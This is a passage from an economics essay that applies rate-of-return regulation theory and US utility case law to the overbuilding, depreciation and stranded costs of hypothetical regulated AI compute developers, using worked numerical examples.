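All these figures rise and fall with the gap between *s* and *r*. If a grateful or careless regulator allowed 12% instead of 10%, the extra return on a five-year chip would double to about 10 cents, and the break-even chance of rejection would be about 9%.

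### When the regulator can change its mind

Assuming a single review at the start makes buildings look safer than they are. If the regulator instead reviews every asset at the start of each year and can exclude its remaining cost from the rate base, a dollar that passes the review earns 2 cents of surplus by the end of the year, and a dollar that fails is lost. These stakes are the same for chips and buildings, so the break-even risk of exclusion is about 1.8% a year for both.

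The building can carry a larger total risk of exclusion only because that risk is spread over more reviews. At a yearly risk of 1.8%, a regulator would exclude about 9% of chips within five years and about half of all buildings within 40. Chips could easily face a higher yearly risk than buildings, since a better chip appears every year or two, while a data center hall can hold several generations of chips. In that case, the developer would have a stronger reason to put its unnecessary spending into buildings.

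Rejection also costs less if the asset has another use. If the developer could recover half the price of rejected chips by selling them or renting them out, the break-even chance of rejection in a single review would rise from 4.8% to about 9%. Selling may be difficult. Cape Fear Advisors found that loan agreements at CoreWeave and two other cloud companies, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell the servers that secure the loans. Renting out the chips by the hour would be easier, at least during a shortage like that of 2026. But a regulator is most likely to find chips idle when demand is weak, which is also when the developer would get least for them, so it could recover much less than half the price.

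Waiting for the next price review would use up a far larger share of the developer's surplus on chips than on buildings. A dollar spent on new five-year chips would bring in 30 cents in the first year, or 2.5 cents a month, if prices covered them, so a wait of about two months would use up the entire 5-cent surplus. A dollar spent on a 40-year building would bring in 12.5 cents in the first year, so the developer could wait about 17 months before losing its entire 17.5-cent surplus.

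If rate reviews were three years apart, as is typical for utilities, a developer would profit from unnecessary chips only by buying them just before a review, unless a formula promptly added new purchases to the rate base.

### Buying every year to stand still

To keep a $100 billion rate base from shrinking, a developer has to replace what it depreciates. If chips last five years and it buys the same amount every year, it must spend about $33 billion a year on them. Just after each year's purchase, it has $33.3 billion of new chips and older chips worth $26.7 billion, $20 billion, $13.3 billion and $6.7 billion, which add up to $100 billion. If the assets lasted 40 years, it would need to buy only about $5 billion of them a year.

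The $33 billion is more than the $20 billion of yearly depreciation in the first worked example because that developer had just bought all its chips. A developer that has been replacing chips for years holds some that are nearly written off. The chips in its $100 billion rate base originally cost $167 billion, and it depreciates a fifth of that each year.

Both developers earn the same surplus of $2 billion a year. The developer that owns chips must spend nearly seven times as much to keep earning it and must defend every purchase to the regulator, which gives the regulator more chances to correct a mistake. If the regulator stopped approving new purchases, the value of the chips in the rate base would fall from $100 billion to $40 billion within two years, while the 40-year assets would still be worth about $90 billion. Customers would keep paying for an unnecessary building for decades.

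### Why a short life does not shrink the distortion

In the model of the monopoly developer, short asset lives make the distortion slightly worse. The earlier worked example used a depreciation rate of 20% a year, as for chips, and the last dollar of compute earned 18 cents, or 64% of its true cost of 28 cents. With depreciation at 3%, roughly the rate for a long-lived building, the average dollar has to earn 13 cents. The last dollar again earns 60% of the average, or 7.8 cents, which is 71% of its true cost of 11 cents.

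The other measures from that example also show more overbuilding with chips. The developer with chips owns about 3.0 times as much capital as an unregulated monopolist, and the one with long-lived assets owns about 2.4 times as much. Under the same square-root assumption about capital and staff, the developer with chips owns 25% more capital than the cheapest mix for its output would require, and the one with long-lived assets owns 19% more. The result hardly changes with the depreciation rates of rate bases that have settled into steady replacement (33% for chips and 5% for long-lived assets). The last dollar then earns 63% of its cost for chips and 69% for long-lived assets.

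The extra return of 5 cents on a dollar of chips is the reward for one purchase, which stays in the rate base for only five years. In the model, profit is (*s* − *r*)*K* a year, so it depends on how much the developer owns, not on how often it has to replace it. Customers repay the depreciation on chips as fully as they do on buildings. Owning another dollar's worth of either therefore adds 2 cents a year to profit for as long as the developer keeps replacing it.

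The developer keeps buying until its revenue is spread too thinly to earn the allowed return on everything it owns. It reaches that point later with chips than with long-lived assets. When chips cost 28 cents a year and the regulator allows 30, the developer can keep average revenue only 7% above cost, so it must use up almost all of its monopoly surplus. With long-lived assets, it may collect 13 cents against a cost of 11, so it can stop sooner, with revenue still 18% above cost. As before, an allowed return closer to the cost of capital paradoxically leads to more overbuilding.

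The model estimates how large the waste could become if the regulator approved every purchase and customers had nowhere else to go, while the extra return per dollar shows how easily the regulator could prevent that waste. For chips, the potential waste is large but the extra return is small, so a credible 5% chance of rejection could stop overbuilding that the model, which leaves out that risk, estimates at tens of billions of dollars. For buildings, the regulator would have to be roughly three times as strict. A forecast needs both calculations, because the model alone would exaggerate the problem with chips and the 5 cents of extra return alone would not show how much a passive regulator could let through.

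### Which parts of a data center would be overbuilt

A real developer owns both chips and buildings and can choose how much to spend on each. *The capital structure of a firm under rate of return regulation* (Fellows, 2015) extends the Averch–Johnson model to a firm with several kinds of capital that can partly replace one another. Its examples come largely from pipelines, where a company can move the same amount of gas by using a wider pipe or a higher pressure.

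Fellows finds that regulation pulls the firm toward longer-lived assets, which he calls the duration effect. If a firm invests a fixed amount every year, the stock it ends up with is

steady-state capital = yearly investment / depreciation rate

so a longer-lived asset builds up a larger stock from the same spending. He proves that if two assets cost the same to finance, a regulated firm owns more of the slower-depreciating one, relative to the other, than an unregulated firm would. The proof depends on the depreciation rate in the accounts, which can differ from the rate at which the asset physically wears out.

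The effect comes from the same discount that, in the single-asset model, makes compute seem cheaper than it is. The discount is the same number of cents per dollar for every asset, so it is a larger share of the cost of an asset that is cheaper to own. If the discount is 5 cents, chips seem to cost 23 cents a year instead of 28, a saving of 18%, and buildings seem to cost 6 cents instead of 11, a saving of 45%.

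Suppose the developer can spend $1 billion on a better-cooled building where chips run faster, which would let it spend $300 million less on chips. The building costs $110 million a year to own and the chips it replaces cost $84 million a year, so an unregulated developer would buy the chips instead. With the discount, the building seems to cost $60 million a year and the chips $69 million, so the regulated developer constructs the building and wastes $26 million a year.

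The cost of finance can strengthen or weaken this pull. Fellows also describes a "yield curve" effect, which pushes a regulated firm toward the assets that are cheapest to finance. Long-term borrowing usually costs more than short-term borrowing, so for a pipeline company this effect tends to favor short-lived assets, counteracting the duration effect. For AI developers it could favor long-lived assets instead, because lenders may charge more for chips that could become obsolete than for a building with a 20-year tenant. If investors required 12% on chips and 7% on buildings, and the regulator allowed 10% on both, Fellows's results imply that the developer would own fewer chips and more buildings than an unregulated one.

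Fellows did not study data centers, but applying the theory to them suggests that land, buildings and power plants would attract more unnecessary investment than chips. If a developer split its spending in the same proportions as Alphabet's infrastructure, with 60% in five-year equipment and 40% in assets that lasted 40 years, the long-lived assets would supply about 70% of the extra return. A $33 billion power plant like the one planned for OpenAI's Ohio campus would bring its owner $5.8 billion of extra return in today's money if it had a 40-year book life, while the same sum spent on five-year chips would bring $1.7 billion.

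How far a developer could shift toward long-lived assets depends on what those assets can replace. Fellows's effect is weak where assets have to be bought in fixed proportions, and most buildings need a more or less fixed amount of equipment to be useful. The effect should be strongest where a long-lived asset replaces something that earns little or no return. For example, a developer could build its own power plant instead of buying electricity, own a campus instead of leasing it, or install expensive cooling equipment to reduce its power bill.

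Unneeded buildings would also be easier to defend than unneeded chips. A developer could tell its regulator that demand would fill an empty hall within three years, and if it was right, the hall would still have 37 years of its 40-year book life left. A chip with a five-year book life that sat idle for the same three years would have lost 60% of its book value.

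## Depreciation schedules and obsolete chips in the rate base

A chip loses book value on the schedule the regulator approves, so its book value may differ from what it is worth. The schedule determines which year's customers pay for the chip's obsolescence. A slow schedule can leave a balance that later customers refuse to pay, or give the developer a reason to keep old chips running.

### Why investors may not care about the schedule

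Suppose a developer buys $100 of chips that last two years, and that *r* and *s* are both 8%. If the regulator charges half the cost to each year, customers pay $58 in the first year ($50 of depreciation and an $8 return) and $54 in the second. If it charges 80% of the cost to the first year, they pay $88 and then $21.60. Discounted at 8%, both sets of payments are worth exactly $100.

The same is true of any schedule that eventually recovers the full cost. Let *B* be the chips' book value at the start of a year and *B*′ their book value at the end. Customers pay the depreciation, *B* − *B*′, plus a return of *rB*:

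payment = (1 + *r*)*B* − *B*′

At the end of the year, investors have this payment and a claim to the remaining book value, *B*′. The two add up to (1 + *r*)*B*, which was worth *B* at the start of the year. So the chips are always worth their book value to investors, whatever the schedule. On the day of purchase, book value equals the price the developer paid.

Richard Schmalensee, an economist at MIT, published a proof of the result in 1989. He restates it in *Statement of Richard Schmalensee, Ph.D. To the Australian Energy Regulator* (2022), where he credits his colleague Stewart Myers with asserting the result, without proof, in 1972. The result holds even if the allowed return changes from year to year, provided that return always matches what investors require at the time.

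Under rate-of-return regulation, the book value of a company's assets determines what it may earn, so a different depreciation schedule changes its earnings to match. An unregulated company's earnings come from the market, so a poor schedule makes its accounts misleading. Harold Hotelling showed in 1925 that an unregulated company's accounts give its true rate of return every year only if the book value of its assets always equals the present value of their future earnings.

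As Schmalensee acknowledges, the proof assumes no risk, competition or taxes. It also assumes that prices bring in exactly the allowed return every year. Awerbuch (1992), in *Depreciation and Profitability under Rate of Return Regulation*, doubts that the result has much practical use for policymakers, and finds that a version of it can fail when a company owns many assets.

It certainly fails when *s* is higher than *r*. With *s* at 10% and *r* at 8%, spreading the cost of five-year chips over ten years would raise the developer's surplus from 5.0 to 8.2 cents per dollar, if customers kept paying. Fellows (2013), in *Not So Fast*, likewise argues that utilities profit by keeping assets on their books longer than necessary. He wants regulators to encourage faster depreciation, which would raise customers' payments at first but cut them substantially in the long term. Some of that saving arises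 only because customers would pay earlier, but when *s* exceeds *r* they would also pay less in present value.

A company that needs cash may still want faster depreciation. The economist Jaffee concluded that a regulated firm should prefer a form of slow depreciation. That analysis assumed that the firm borrowed all its money, and it ignored the need for earnings to cover the interest. A reply, *Depreciation in a Simple Regulatory Model*, added shareholders and the interest requirement, and found that the firm does best when depreciation is fastest early in an asset's life. An AI developer with chip loans due in three to five years could be in a similar position.

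### Charging for the fall in chip prices

Neutrality means that investors are equally well off under each schedule, but it doesn't show which schedule gives customers the right prices. Rogerson (2011), in *On the Relationship Between Historic Cost, Forward Looking Cost and Long Run Marginal Cost*, answers that question for assets whose replacements keep getting cheaper. Under his "relative replacement cost" rule, each year's capital charge (depreciation plus return) is proportional to that year's cost of replacing the capacity the asset still provides. The charges, discounted at *r*, must add up to the purchase price.

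For a chip that works equally well throughout its life, the rule is

charge in year *i* = *c* × (1 − *f*)^(*i* − 1)

where *f* is the yearly fall in the price of equal capacity and *c* is the first year's charge, chosen so that the developer exactly recovers its cost. Suppose the chip lasts five years, *f* is 30%, and *r* and *s* are both 8%. The table compares the rule with straight-line depreciation for chips that cost $100.

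| Year | Straight-line: charge ($) | Straight-line: book value at year-end ($) | Rogerson's rule: charge ($) | Rogerson's rule: book value at year-end ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 80.0 | 42.9 | 65.1 |
| 2 | 26.4 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 14.7 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 0 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Total | 124.0 | | 119.0 | |

Both columns of charges are worth $100 today, even though their totals differ.

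The first-year charge is high because a developer that needs capacity now has to give up next year's lower price. If it buys an extra $100 of chips today, it avoids buying the same capacity for $70 next year. That $70 is worth $64.80 today, so having the capacity a year early costs $35.20. The chips will also wear out a year earlier, so every later replacement comes a year sooner, which brings the cost to $39.70 today, or $42.90 at the end of the year. If chip prices never fell, the charge would be a level $25 a year. Rogerson proves that faster technical progress always raises the right charge in the early years and lowers it later.

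Straight-line depreciation would be about right for a five-year chip if equal capacity became roughly 6% cheaper each year. The 30% annual decline in the table is an assumption, but 6% looks too low because the rent for Nvidia's A100 fell by about 18% a year. At that rate, the charge under Rogerson's rule would start at $35 and end at $16.

The rule assumes that everyone knows in advance how fast prices will fall. Nobody writing a schedule for the H100 in October 2025 could have anticipated that its rent would rise in 2026. A regulator could instead estimate each year what it would cost to replace the developer's capacity and charge customers a share of that amount. Telephone regulators in many countries adopted this method, called forward-looking cost, because they thought rapid progress made original purchase prices a poor guide. Rogerson shows that either method can produce the right prices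 when progress is predictable. He adds that purchase records are harder to manipulate than estimates, and that a regulator could use low estimates to avoid repaying investments it had already approved. But he accepts that yearly estimates might work better when progress is uncertain. They might also be easier to make for AI chips than for telephone equipment, because many companies rent out the same chips at prices a regulator can observe.

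### Today's customers, later customers and rivals

Suppose a developer has just bought $100 billion of chips and spends $30 billion a year on everything else. Ignoring taxes, it would have to collect $58 billion in the first year under straight-line depreciation and $73 billion under Rogerson's rule. With the same chips and demand, it would have to collect $52 billion in the fifth year under straight-line depreciation and $40 billion under the rule. The rule would therefore make AI about a quarter more expensive at first and about a fifth cheaper by the end. Customers whose work isn't urgent, such as processing an archive, would have a reason to delay it until prices fell.

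Straight-line depreciation would also shut out efficient rivals at first and let in inefficient ones later. This assumes that competition keeps chip rents in line with the cost of new capacity, so that a rival renting its chips pays the amounts in the Rogerson column. In the first year the rival pays $42.90 for capacity that the regulated developer provides for $28.00, so even a rival that needs a third fewer chips would have trouble matching the developer's price. By the third year the rival pays $21.00 and the developer has to charge $24.80. By the fifth, the developer's charge is more than twice the rival's.

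The developer could then be left with a stranded cost, which is the undepreciated cost of an asset that no longer earns enough to recover it. If rivals arrive after two years, the developer still has $60 to recover on every $100 of chips. Matching the rivals' prices for the next three years would bring in only $40.30, valued at the time they arrive, so the developer would lose almost $20. It could have avoided the loss by collecting $14.90 more in the first year and $3.60 more in the second, as Rogerson's rule would have required. It could not make up the loss after the rivals arrive, because higher prices would drive customers away.

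Crew and Kleindorfer (1992), in *Economic Depreciation and the Regulated Firm under Competition and Technological Change*, call the time before this point the "window of opportunity" for recovering capital. They show that a regulated monopoly facing new competitors should recover more of its costs early, and that if regulators wait too long, the company is certain to lose some of its capital. Their conclusions apply to both price caps and rate-of-return regulation. For a power plant, the window might stay open for years after a new technology appears, but in the chip example, most of the extra money has to come from the first year's customers.

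A developer whose allowed return is too high has to weigh this danger against the surplus from slow depreciation. With *s* at 10%, straight-line depreciation gives it a surplus of 5.0 cents on a dollar of chips, against 4.1 cents under the faster schedule from Rogerson's rule. But if rivals arrive after two years and the developer has to match their prices, straight-line depreciation leaves it about 17 cents worse off in today's money than the faster schedule would. It would therefore prefer the faster schedule if it thought the chance of this was above about 5%. A developer facing competition like that of 2026 would probably ask for fast depreciation, while one with an exclusive federal charter would have more to gain from slow depreciation.

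### Where prices settle

Most developers would own chips of several ages, so their prices would reflect an average of old and new costs. Nezlobin, Rajan and Reichelstein (2012), in *Dynamics of Rate-of-Return Regulation*, find that, under fairly broad conditions, such prices can settle at only one level. That level is below long-run marginal cost if the regulator's schedule is faster than Rogerson's and above it if the schedule is slower. Long-run marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit of service when the firm can adjust its capacity.

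In one example, equipment works perfectly for 25 years, its price never changes, and the cost of capital is 12%. Straight-line depreciation is too fast under these conditions, and customers end up paying only about 80% of the long-run marginal cost of capacity. The company still breaks even because it charged too much in its early years.

Straight-line depreciation is likely to be too slow for AI chips, so prices would start too low and end too high. Suppose a developer buys the same amount of capacity every year, the price of that capacity falls 30% a year, and each chip lasts five years. The oldest chips in use will have cost more than four times as much as the newest. With straight-line depreciation, the average capital charge would be about 28% higher than the long-run marginal cost of capacity.

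Growth can hide the problem. Nezlobin and colleagues find that a growing market brings prices closer to long-run marginal cost, and that the gap disappears if the market grows at a rate equal to the cost of capital. Extending their reasoning to falling chip prices implies that the gap disappears when the developer's spending on chips grows by 8% a year. If spending grows faster, prices fall below long-run marginal cost. A developer that doubled the capacity it bought each year would increase its spending by 40% a year. Most of its chips would be new, and its capital charge would be about 11% too low. If its purchases leveled off, the charge would rise within a few years to 28% too high, at a time when slower growth had made customers harder to find.

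Biglaiser and Riordan's *Dynamics of Price Regulation* (2000) studies what they call naive rate-of-return regulation, which leaves out parts of economic depreciation. As Nezlobin and colleagues explain, old equipment in the model in that paper becomes obsolete while it still works, but naive regulation keeps it in the rate base. Biglaiser and Riordan conclude that prices then have to cover old investments that the company has not depreciated enough, and that these high prices discourage customers, so the company eventually has too little capacity.

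Having little useful capacity does not necessarily contradict the prediction of overbuilding, because a company can still have a large rate base. Suppose a regulator spread the cost of five-year chips evenly over ten years and kept them in the rate base after the developer had retired them. Five years after a $100 purchase, customers would still owe $50 for the retired chips, while new chips that did the same work would cost $17. The higher prices needed to recover the $50 could drive away customers whom the developer could have served profitably if prices only had to cover the new chips.

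### The telephone companies' missing depreciation

American telephone companies had this problem on a large scale. Lawton (1988), in *Telecommunications Modernization*, reviews three studies that found the companies' equipment had somewhat longer book lives than similar assets at unregulated firms. The cost of switching (connecting calls) had fallen dramatically since 1965, and digital switches were replacing machines that customers had not finished paying for. By the 1980s people in the industry spoke of a "twenty-six billion dollar reserve deficiency." The depreciation reserve is the total depreciation a company has charged so far, and it is deficient when that total is less than the equipment's true age and remaining life would justify.

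Regulators were slow to deal with outdated depreciation schedules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal telephone regulator, began studying depreciation in 1973, according to *Memorandum Opinion* by the federal district judge Coughenour. In 1980 it adopted the "remaining life" method, which spreads an asset's undepreciated cost over the years it is now expected to last. The appeals judge Wald recounts that when the FCC applied the method to Southern Bell in 1983, the company went to court for faster depreciation.

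Lawton reports that the remaining-life method was also the most popular remedy among state regulators. The next most popular was to calculate the deficiency and charge it to customers separately over a set period. The FCC used this second approach too, as it explained in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1992). Shareholders also bore some of the cost. AT&T wrote off $3.2 billion, MCI $448 million and US Sprint $356 million, in each case partly because of modernization.

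In December 1999 the FCC gave large local telephone companies more freedom over depreciation, including a wider range of permitted lives for digital switches. The following year, according to another FCC order, a group of local companies was still proposing to close the gap between depreciation in their regulatory and financial accounts.

Replacing a switch earlier than its schedule assumed would also create a deficiency, so the deficiency does not prove that the companies kept old switches too long. But Lawton explains that a regulator might have been reluctant to approve a replacement because customers would have to pay off the old equipment while also paying for the new equipment, before the new technology had attracted enough business to share the cost. In one scenario Lawton discusses, an innovation takes 10 to 30 years to reach 90% of homes. The companies had a reason to replace equipment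 quickly, because they wanted modern networks to compete in unregulated markets and regulation all but guaranteed that their telephone customers would pay for those networks.

The same remedies would have to work much faster for AI chips. Suppose a regulator gives a $100 chip a six-year life and learns after three years that it will last only one more. Under the remaining-life method, annual depreciation would jump from about $16.70 to $50 in the fourth year. Telephone regulators could spread a correction over the many years that equipment stayed in use, but a regulator of AI developers might have to choose between a sudden price increase and charging customers for chips that no longer serve them.

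### Too much old equipment and too much new

The electricity industry provides stronger evidence that regulation can delay the retirement of old equipment. In *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant (2024) study how American utilities responded when natural gas became cheaper. Between 2006 and 2018, 26.0% of coal capacity closed in states that had opened generation to competition, compared with 17.2% in regulated states. Davis and Weber also find that regulation distorts plant closure decisions, since some regulated owners have a strong incentive to keep capital-intensive equipment running.

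Other differences between the states could explain part of that gap, but the way utilities ran their plants supports the same conclusion. *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026), Marginal Revolution's discussion of the study, explains that plants in competitive states cut back much more than those in regulated states when burning coal cost more than buying electricity. Regulated utilities had a reason to burn expensive coal, because using an old plant helped show that it still belonged in the rate base. Slow reactions alone don't explain the difference, since both groups responded about equally to the price of gas.

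Gowrisankaran and colleagues simulated how regulated utilities would respond to a sudden drop in gas prices. Over the next 30 years, the simulated utilities retired 53% of their coal capacity and increased their efficient gas capacity by 296%. A company that minimized costs retired most of its coal plants and added only 58% more gas capacity. These simulations suggest that a regulated company can keep too much old equipment while buying too much new equipment. An AI developer could do the same by giving its oldest chips low-value work while adding new ones to its rate base.

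### When to replace a working chip

Suppose a developer has three-year-old chips that cost $100 new and have a book value of $40 under straight-line depreciation. They still work but cost $30 a year to run. New chips would cost $34 and could do the same work for $10 a year. Under Rogerson's rule, the new capacity costs $14.70 for the coming year, so the total including running costs is $24.70. Replacing the old chips now would save $5.30 over the year compared with waiting. The $40 is irrelevant to the decision because the developer has already spent the money.

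Regulation can make the $40 relevant. If the regulator removes retired chips from the rate base and does not let the developer recover their remaining cost, the developer loses $40 by replacing them. With *s* at 10%, the surplus on the new chips would be worth only $1.70 today, so the developer would keep the old chips running and customers would pay the higher electricity bill.

Letting the developer recover the $40 after it retires the chips removes its reason to delay, but gives it a reason to replace chips too early. If the old chips cost only $20 a year to run, replacing them would waste $4.70 over the year, but the developer would still gain $1.70. This would be a form of overbuilding, even though every new chip would be more efficient than the one it replaced.

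*Depreciation Policies in Regulated Companies* (1989) shows that a regulated firm may rationally base maintenance and replacement decisions on accounting depreciation, which would be uneconomic for an unregulated firm. It also identifies a class of depreciation rules that removes this incentive. In the chip example, a schedule based on Rogerson's rule would reduce the remaining book value from $40 to about $22. That is still too high, because the schedule accounts for cheaper chips but not for lower running costs. Because the old chips cost $30 a year to run, they are no longer worth using, and a schedule that followed their market value would already have reached zero.

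A price cap fixes prices for several years regardless of the developer's costs, so it works like a long delay between rate cases. The developer would keep the $5.30 saved by replacing the old chips, so it would replace them. If the old chips cost only $20 a year to run, the developer would bear the $4.70 loss from replacing them, so it would wait. Biglaiser and Riordan likewise find that price caps lead to more efficient replacement than naive rate-of-return regulation. This advantage depends on how long the cap lasts, because a regulator that soon reset prices to match the developer's book costs would make the $40 affect the decision again.

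## How the law treats idle and obsolete plant

When a developer retires chips early, or buys chips that nobody needs, its customers or investors must bear the cost still on the books. American utility regulators use two tests to divide that cost, and courts intervene if the resulting prices leave investors too little. The leading cases concern waterworks, gas wells, streetcars and nuclear reactors. No court has applied them to AI chips, so any conclusion about how they would apply is an inference.

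### Two tests for the same plant

Regulators who apply the prudence test ask whether an investment was reasonable given what the company knew or should have known at the time, regardless of how the investment turned out. Under the used-and-useful test, they ask only whether the asset now serves customers.

The prudence test and the used-and-useful test can conflict. Suppose a developer forecasts demand carefully and buys a $10 billion cluster, but the expected customers choose a rival's new model and the chips sit idle. The purchase was prudent, but the cluster is not used and useful. If the developer then buys a second cluster at an inflated price without asking for other bids, and an unexpected surge in demand fills it, that cluster is used and useful even though the purchase was imprudent.

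The overbuilding Averch and Johnson described would often pass the used-and-useful test, because the developer in their model keeps every chip busy. A regulator could catch it under the prudence test, but only by asking whether the developer should have hired more engineers instead of buying so many chips.

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), Chief Justice William Rehnquist explained the theories behind the tests. Under the older "fair value" rule, which the Court adopted in 1898, the public uses a company's property and owes a return on its current value. A successful plant can earn more than it cost to build, and a failed one earns nothing, much as in a competitive market. In 1923 Justice Louis Brandeis proposed instead that the public uses the investors' money and owes a standard return on whatever they prudently spent. Investors would then take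 less risk, but would gain nothing extra when a plant turned out to be worth more than it cost.

Brandeis thought fair value was unworkable because nobody could observe it. Power plants were rarely sold, and a regulator couldn't value them by their earnings because it set those earnings itself. His objection is weaker for AI chips, which have resale and rental prices.

### A fair return on fair value, or on cost

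The rule that a utility's return should match its risks goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923). A West Virginia water company had complained that the state commission set its rates too low. The Court agreed and held that the company was entitled to such a return on the current value of its property. *Valuation, depreciation and the rate base* quotes a passage in which the Court found that the commission had, among other errors, given too little weight to the rise in construction costs by 1920.

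Valuation at current prices helped the water company because prices had gone up, but it would usually hurt an AI developer. A two-year-old cluster that cost $10 billion might have a book value of $6 billion but cost only $4 billion to replace. At a 10% rate of return, the developer would earn $400 million a year on the replacement cost instead of $600 million on the book value. In a year like 2026, when a shortage raised the rent of older chips, the same method could work in the developer's favor.

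Regulators have been free to use original cost since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944). The commission had ordered Hope, a gas company in West Virginia, to cut its rates by at least $3.6 million a year. The commission calculated a rate base of $33.7 million from original cost and allowed a return of 6.5%, while Hope wanted a rate base of $66 million, based on what its property would cost to rebuild, and a return of at least 8%. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that judges should look at the overall effect of a rate order and leave the method to the regulator. Rates are lawful if they let the company operate successfully, keep its finances sound, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risk.

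For years Hope had charged the cost of drilling wells to operating expenses. When it later asked to include about $17 million of this spending in its rate base, the commission refused, reasoning that customers would pay twice. The Court upheld the commission's order without deciding whether this refusal fitted Brandeis's theory. An AI developer would also come under regulation late, and a regulator could likewise refuse to let it add training runs that it had already expensed.

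Hope had written off about $46 million of its property before federal regulation began. The commission decided that only $22.3 million of this was justified and deducted only that amount, which left Hope with a larger rate base. A developer that had written off its chips too quickly might ask for the same correction, and could then earn a return on old chips worth almost nothing in its own accounts.

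### When the market has already destroyed the value

By the early 1940s the Market Street Railway was running obsolete streetcars in San Francisco and competing with a city-owned line that charged five cents. The company had raised its fare from five cents to seven and lost riders. California's Railroad Commission ordered a six-cent fare, which it expected to produce a return of about 6% on $7.95 million, the price at which the company had offered to sell its system to the city. The company carried the system on its books at $41.8 million.

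In *Market Street Railway Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the commission's order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no responsible person would think of rebuilding the company's system, and that constitutional due process "has not and cannot be applied to insure values" that economic forces have destroyed. The company invoked *Hope*, but Jackson replied that the tests in that case did not apply to a business that could not attract capital at any price.

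A regulator could therefore value an AI developer's obsolete cluster at its second-hand price. If a cluster with a book value of $6 billion lost the same share of its value as the streetcars did, about $1.1 billion would remain in the rate base.

The decision is limited because Jackson distinguished the railway from utilities that could earn more if regulators let them. A developer with an exclusive federal charter might be able to make captive customers pay for obsolete chips, and could argue that the regulator had destroyed the chips' value by forbidding the charge. A developer whose customers had already left for cheap open models would more closely resemble the railway.

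The railway also had about 70 cars in storage because it lacked the staff to run them. The city tried to rent the cars, but the company refused, and the commission attributed the refusal to fear of competition. An AI developer with idle chips might refuse to rent them to rivals for the same reason, even though the rent would reduce what its own customers pay.

### Canceled reactors in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

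Jersey Central Power & Light began its Forked River nuclear station when governments were encouraging utilities to build reactors. Demand then grew more slowly than forecast, and delays pushed up the cost. The company abandoned the project in 1980, after investing $397 million that everyone agreed was prudent. FERC, the federal energy regulator, let it recover the money over 15 years but, without a hearing, refused any return on the unpaid balance. The company had asked only for enough to cover its interest and the fixed dividends on its preferred shares. It said it had paid its ordinary shareholders nothing for four years and could not borrow long term.

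In *Jersey Central Power & Light Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit threw out FERC's order and told it to hold a hearing. Judge Robert Bork called the used-and-useful test "one of several permissible tools of ratemaking." FERC could apply it, but then had to check whether the resulting prices struck a reasonable balance between investors and customers. If they did not, FERC could enlarge the rate base, raise the allowed return, or do both. The court did not decide whether the company should get more money. Four judges dissented, objecting that any utility could now force a hearing by alleging financial trouble.

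Judge Kenneth Starr, who joined the majority, wrote that the prudence test alone would protect investors almost completely from bad luck, while the used-and-useful test alone would favor customers too heavily. An airline must bear the loss if it buys planes for passengers who never come, and Starr saw no reason to spare utilities from every such risk. He thought investors and customers should normally share the cost of a project like Forked River, since both had stood to benefit from it.

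Under this ruling, a regulator of AI developers could not automatically exclude a failed cluster if the developer had credible evidence that it would lose access to capital. The regulator would first have to examine the whole company's finances, which takes time. Jersey Central filed for its new rates in March 1982, and chips bought then with a five-year book life would have been almost fully depreciated by the time the court ordered a hearing. The prices in force during a dispute over chips could therefore matter almost as much as the outcome.

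*Duquesne* arose from a 1967 plan by Duquesne Light, Pennsylvania Power and other utilities to build seven nuclear units. The group canceled four of them in 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the Three Mile Island accident had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent about $35 million on the four and Pennsylvania Power nearly $10 million. The state commission found their decisions prudent at every stage and let them recover the money over 10 years. But Pennsylvania had enacted a law in December 1982 against charging customers for an electric plant before it was used and useful, and the state's highest court ruled that the law barred any recovery.

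The utilities argued that the law took their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the total effect on the companies was small. Duquesne could still earn 11.64% on a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion. Its canceled plants equaled about 1.9% of that rate base, and losing the yearly payments reduced its revenue by 0.4%. Rehnquist noted that the commission could lawfully have repaid the money and then cut the allowed return to leave the companies with the same revenue. For Duquesne, this would have required a cut of about 0.2 percentage points in the overall return.

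A failed AI cluster could be a much larger share of its owner's business. The developer in the first worked example has $100 billion of new compute, an allowed return of 10% and revenue of $62 billion. If the regulator excluded a $10 billion cluster entirely, the developer would lose $2 billion of depreciation and $1 billion of return in the first year, or about 5% of its revenue. Investors would earn 7% on their $100 billion. If they required 8%, the developer would have a much better constitutional argument than Duquesne had, although it might still lose.

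The Court also warned that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it arbitrarily switched methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but never received the gains on good ones. A regulator might be tempted to do this with AI chips by valuing them at market prices when rents fell and at original cost when rents rose. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two other justices, added that although a regulator need not include every prudent investment in its formula, judges might have to count all of them when deciding whether investors had received a fair return.

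In 1985 Pennsylvania's legislature again allowed the commission to let utilities recover prudent spending on canceled plants, but the change came too late to affect this case.

### Dividing a $10 billion loss

These cases leave a regulator with many options. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a cluster that never serves a customer, and any payments run for five years. Investors require 8%, the allowed return is 10%, and the developer borrowed half the money at 5%. The table ignores taxes and assumes the chips have no resale value.

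| Treatment | Customers pay in total ($ billion) | Value of payments today ($ billion) | Investors' gain or loss today ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost, with a 10% return | 13.0 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| Full cost, with interest on the borrowed half | 10.8 | 8.6 | −1.4 |
| Full cost, without a return | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Half the cost, with a 10% return | 6.5 | 5.3 | −4.7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −10.0 |

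The first row is the worst case for customers. The developer earns $500 million on an idle cluster, the same as it would on one that was always busy, so it has no financial reason to care which it builds.

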